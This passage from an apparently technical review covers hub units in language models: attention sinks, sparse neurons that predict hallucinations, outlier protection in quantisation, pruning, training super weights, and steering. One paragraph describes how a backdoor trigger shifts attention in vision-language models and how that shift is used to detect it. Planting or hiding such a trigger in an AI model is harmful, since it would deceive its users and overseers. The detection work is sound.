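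SinkProbe needs the attention weights, so it works only on models whose weights are available. It may also work less well in models with gated attention, which have hardly any sinks, though the gate values in those models might contain a similar signal.

A change in the usual sink can also reveal a backdoor. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) examined vision-language models trained to respond to a trigger such as "zzzz". An ordinary model gave most of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, while a model with the backdoor gave most of it to the trigger. This shift appeared during the same training that created the backdoor. The paper builds a detection method on this difference. Detecting the shift would still require an input that contains the trigger.

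### Monitoring a few specific neurons

A monitor can also work without hubs. *H-Neurons* (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict hallucinations. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu et al., 2026) tested this in two models, each with 4 billion parameters and 348,160 MLP neurons.

They asked each question ten times and kept only the questions that a model always or never answered correctly. They then trained a classifier with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, which left it using between two and nine neurons, depending on the model and the questions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.612 on questions from web searches to 0.974 on biomedical questions. The classifier may do worse in ordinary use, because leaving out questions with mixed results removes the hardest cases.

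Other neurons could have been used instead. In one of the models, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the classifier had not selected. With a different penalty, at most a quarter of the same neurons ranked at the top. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. A few neurons can therefore make a good monitor for one kind of question without being hubs or the only location of a behaviour.

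### Protecting outliers in quantised models

Identifying hubs is most clearly useful for protecting them when compressing a model. Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and can make the model faster. In the earlier example, one outlier of 60 forced an 8-bit format to use steps of about 0.47.

LLM.int8(), the method that Dettmers and colleagues developed, handles the outlier dimensions separately. When the model multiplies an input x by a weight matrix, the calculation becomes

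xW ≈ Σ(outliers) x(j) × w(j) + Σ(others) x(j) × w(j)

where w(j) is row j of the matrix. The model computes the first sum with 16-bit numbers and the second with 8-bit numbers. If the largest remaining value is 3.5, the steps shrink from 0.47 to 0.028, and only values below about 0.014 become zero.

The protection takes little extra memory, since keeping six of 4,096 dimensions at 16 bits raises the average from 8 bits per number to 8.01. Dettmers and colleagues reported no loss of performance in models with up to 175 billion parameters. Eight-bit formats are now routine. For example, Subramanian and colleagues used one to measure the perplexity of two models, which needed about 9 to 10 gigabytes of memory instead of the 17 to 19 they would have needed at 16 bits.

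Yu and colleagues found that simple rounding became competitive with more elaborate quantisation methods when they kept the activation spikes produced by super weights at high precision.

An engineer can also remove the outliers by rotating the axes. A suitable rotation turns the vector (60, 0, 0, 0) into (30, 30, 30, 30), which has the same length but no outlier. Applying the opposite rotation to the weights leaves the output unchanged:

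(xR)(RᵀW) = xW

Rotating a vector with 4,096 coordinates can turn a single value of 60 into 4,096 values of about 0.94. The rotated model computes the same function but no longer has an outlier dimension at that point. The axes in which a model stores its vectors therefore partly determine which residual dimensions look like hubs.

Training a model without outliers makes protection less necessary. Kaul and colleagues changed the attention formula and the optimiser to prevent outliers, and storing the weights in 4 bits then raised perplexity by 0.3, compared with 3,565 without the changes.

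### Pruning the least connected dimensions

Hubs can also guide pruning, which deletes parts of a model to make it smaller, by showing which parts to keep. When Zheng and colleagues disabled the least connected quarter of dimensions in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model's exam accuracy was still just above 51%. When they instead chose the quarter with Wanda, a standard pruning method that uses activations, accuracy was about 30%.

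The comparison favours degree less than it appears to, because Wanda was designed to rank individual weights rather than remove whole dimensions. Setting dimensions to zero in one layer also saves little computing, because later layers write to the same dimensions again. Zheng and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, but it does suggest that degree is a reasonable guide to which dimensions a layer can lose.

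### Training only the super weights

If a few weights are indispensable, a developer might hope to adapt a model cheaply by training only those. Subramanian and colleagues tried this with OLMo-1B on school science questions and compared it with other ways of training a small number of values:

| Weights trained | Trainable values | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.7% |
| Super weight positions | 100 | 25.3% |
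| Super weight positions | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| Super weight positions and their neighbours | about 36,900 | 25.6% |
| Random positions in the same matrices | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| LoRA in the same matrices | 1.31 million | 68.8% |
| LoRA in the attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.9% |

Training the super weight positions reduced the model's accuracy to chance, while training the same number of random positions improved it slightly. The failure also occurred in OLMo-7B, where accuracy fell from 73.3% to about 26%. The random control is weaker evidence because it comes from a single run of the smaller model.

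LoRA (low-rank adaptation) works differently. It leaves the original matrix W alone and adds a correction,

ΔW = (α/r) × B × A

where A and B are two thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension and α sets the size of the correction. For an attention matrix in OLMo-1B with r = 8, training 32,768 values changes all 4.2 million entries in a coordinated way. That is fewer trainable values than in the largest super weight experiment.

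Subramanian and colleagues conclude that changing important weights in isolation breaks their relationship with the rest of the layer. A simpler explanation, that the training steps were too large for these weights, could also account for much of the damage. A weight's effect on the output is its value multiplied by the activation it receives. The optimiser takes steps of similar size for every weight, but super weights receive very large activations. Changing a weight by 0.01 changes the output by 0.001 when the activation is 0.1, but by 10 when the activation is 1,000. All the training runs used the same learning rate, so smaller steps might have avoided the collapse.

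It is also unclear how many of the trained positions were super weights. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether they were selected by size or by activation spikes, and removing just two weights ruined OLMo-1B in the earlier experiment. Training only the other large weights would show whether those two cause the failure. Either way, a weight that is essential to a model is not necessarily a good one to adjust.

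### Steering hubs and specific units

Steering pushes a model's output in a chosen direction by changing its activations while it runs. A good steering target makes it possible to change the intended behaviour without affecting others. Steering a hub is likely to affect other behaviours too, because many other units respond to it.

The effect of steering with a dense feature, one that is active on a large share of tokens, may depend on the text. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues steered with the dense features whose meaning changes between documents, and found that the topic each feature promoted also changed from document to document. They counted only cases in which steering changed a judge's verdict about the continuation, so the features did have an effect, but a developer could not have predicted the effect from a fixed label.

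The second problem is that a dense feature may affect every prediction. Altering the pair that regulates the model's confidence, for example, would change far more than one behaviour. But Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that removing other features in similar directions had almost no effect, so frequent activation doesn't guarantee influence.

He et al. found that disturbing the hubs of their vision-language models substantially changed the models' answers. This is evidence that the hubs influence the answers, but a large change can also result from a general failure of the model. To show that hubs can be used to control the answers, an experiment has to include an intervention that produces a particular answer and leaves unrelated abilities intact.

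Arora and colleagues came closer to this with a single MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked the model 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer that one, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. For this question, they traced a circuit of 257 neurons and identified 23 with especially clear meanings, which they sorted into six groups.

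Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's apparent role. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. The group for the general idea of a state was the exception.

They then took the most influential neuron in the group that promotes capitals, number 8079 in layer 23, and multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2. In most of the 50 questions, changing this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. The neuron isn't one of the 12 always-on neurons, which Arora and colleagues had already excluded, so a unit can have a strong and predictable effect on one step of a computation without being a general hub. The experiment covered only one kind of question, so it doesn't show how the change would affect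 other tasks.

Specific features in Geneformer had weaker but similarly consistent effects. Kendiukhov amplified 14 features whose activity tracks the development of immune cells. Multiplying the activation of any of the three layer 17 features by five moved the model's predictions towards those for a mature cell in every cell he tested, but only by about 0.001 to 0.003 in cosine similarity. The two layer 5 features he steered are not among that layer's 20 best-connected. He did not steer the hubs, so their effects are unknown.

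However, choosing a specific unit doesn't guarantee control. *Detection Without Correction* steered seven models along the directions its probes had used to detect hallucinations, but corrected none of the errors. Cavus and colleagues set nine of their hallucination neurons to zero, and accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered it slightly, to 49.0%. If the neurons had been causing the hallucinations, removing them should have raised accuracy.

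A fair comparison would steer a hub and a task-specific neuron until both changed the intended answer equally often, then measure the damage to unrelated tasks. The ablations by Li and Subramani suggest that the task-specific neuron would do less damage, because their neuron circuits were much more specific to a task than their circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks.

### Concentrated dependence as a weakness

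When a model depends heavily on a few values, an error in those values can do a great deal of damage, whether it comes from faulty compression, faulty storage or a deliberate change. Fahradyan and colleagues set the four largest activations in a small image transformer to zero, and its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 59.4%. Setting the six largest to zero in Pythia-160M lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%. Zeroing random activations instead changed accuracy by less than one point in both models. Because the outliers are so few, they are easy to protect during quantisation.

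Not every heavy-tailed map implies this kind of weakness. Geneformer's roughly 70 best-connected features have only a small share of the connections Kendiukhov counted. He suggests that the model may be unexpectedly fragile at these features, but it is not yet known whether it would fail without them.

If a model does depend on a few hubs, a developer can at least protect them with little effort. OLMo-1B has more than a billion parameters, but checking that its two known super weights are intact takes almost no time, and storing a spare copy of them takes almost no space. A model whose computation is spread over thousands of ordinary units has no such short list to check, though an error in any one of them should also matter much less.
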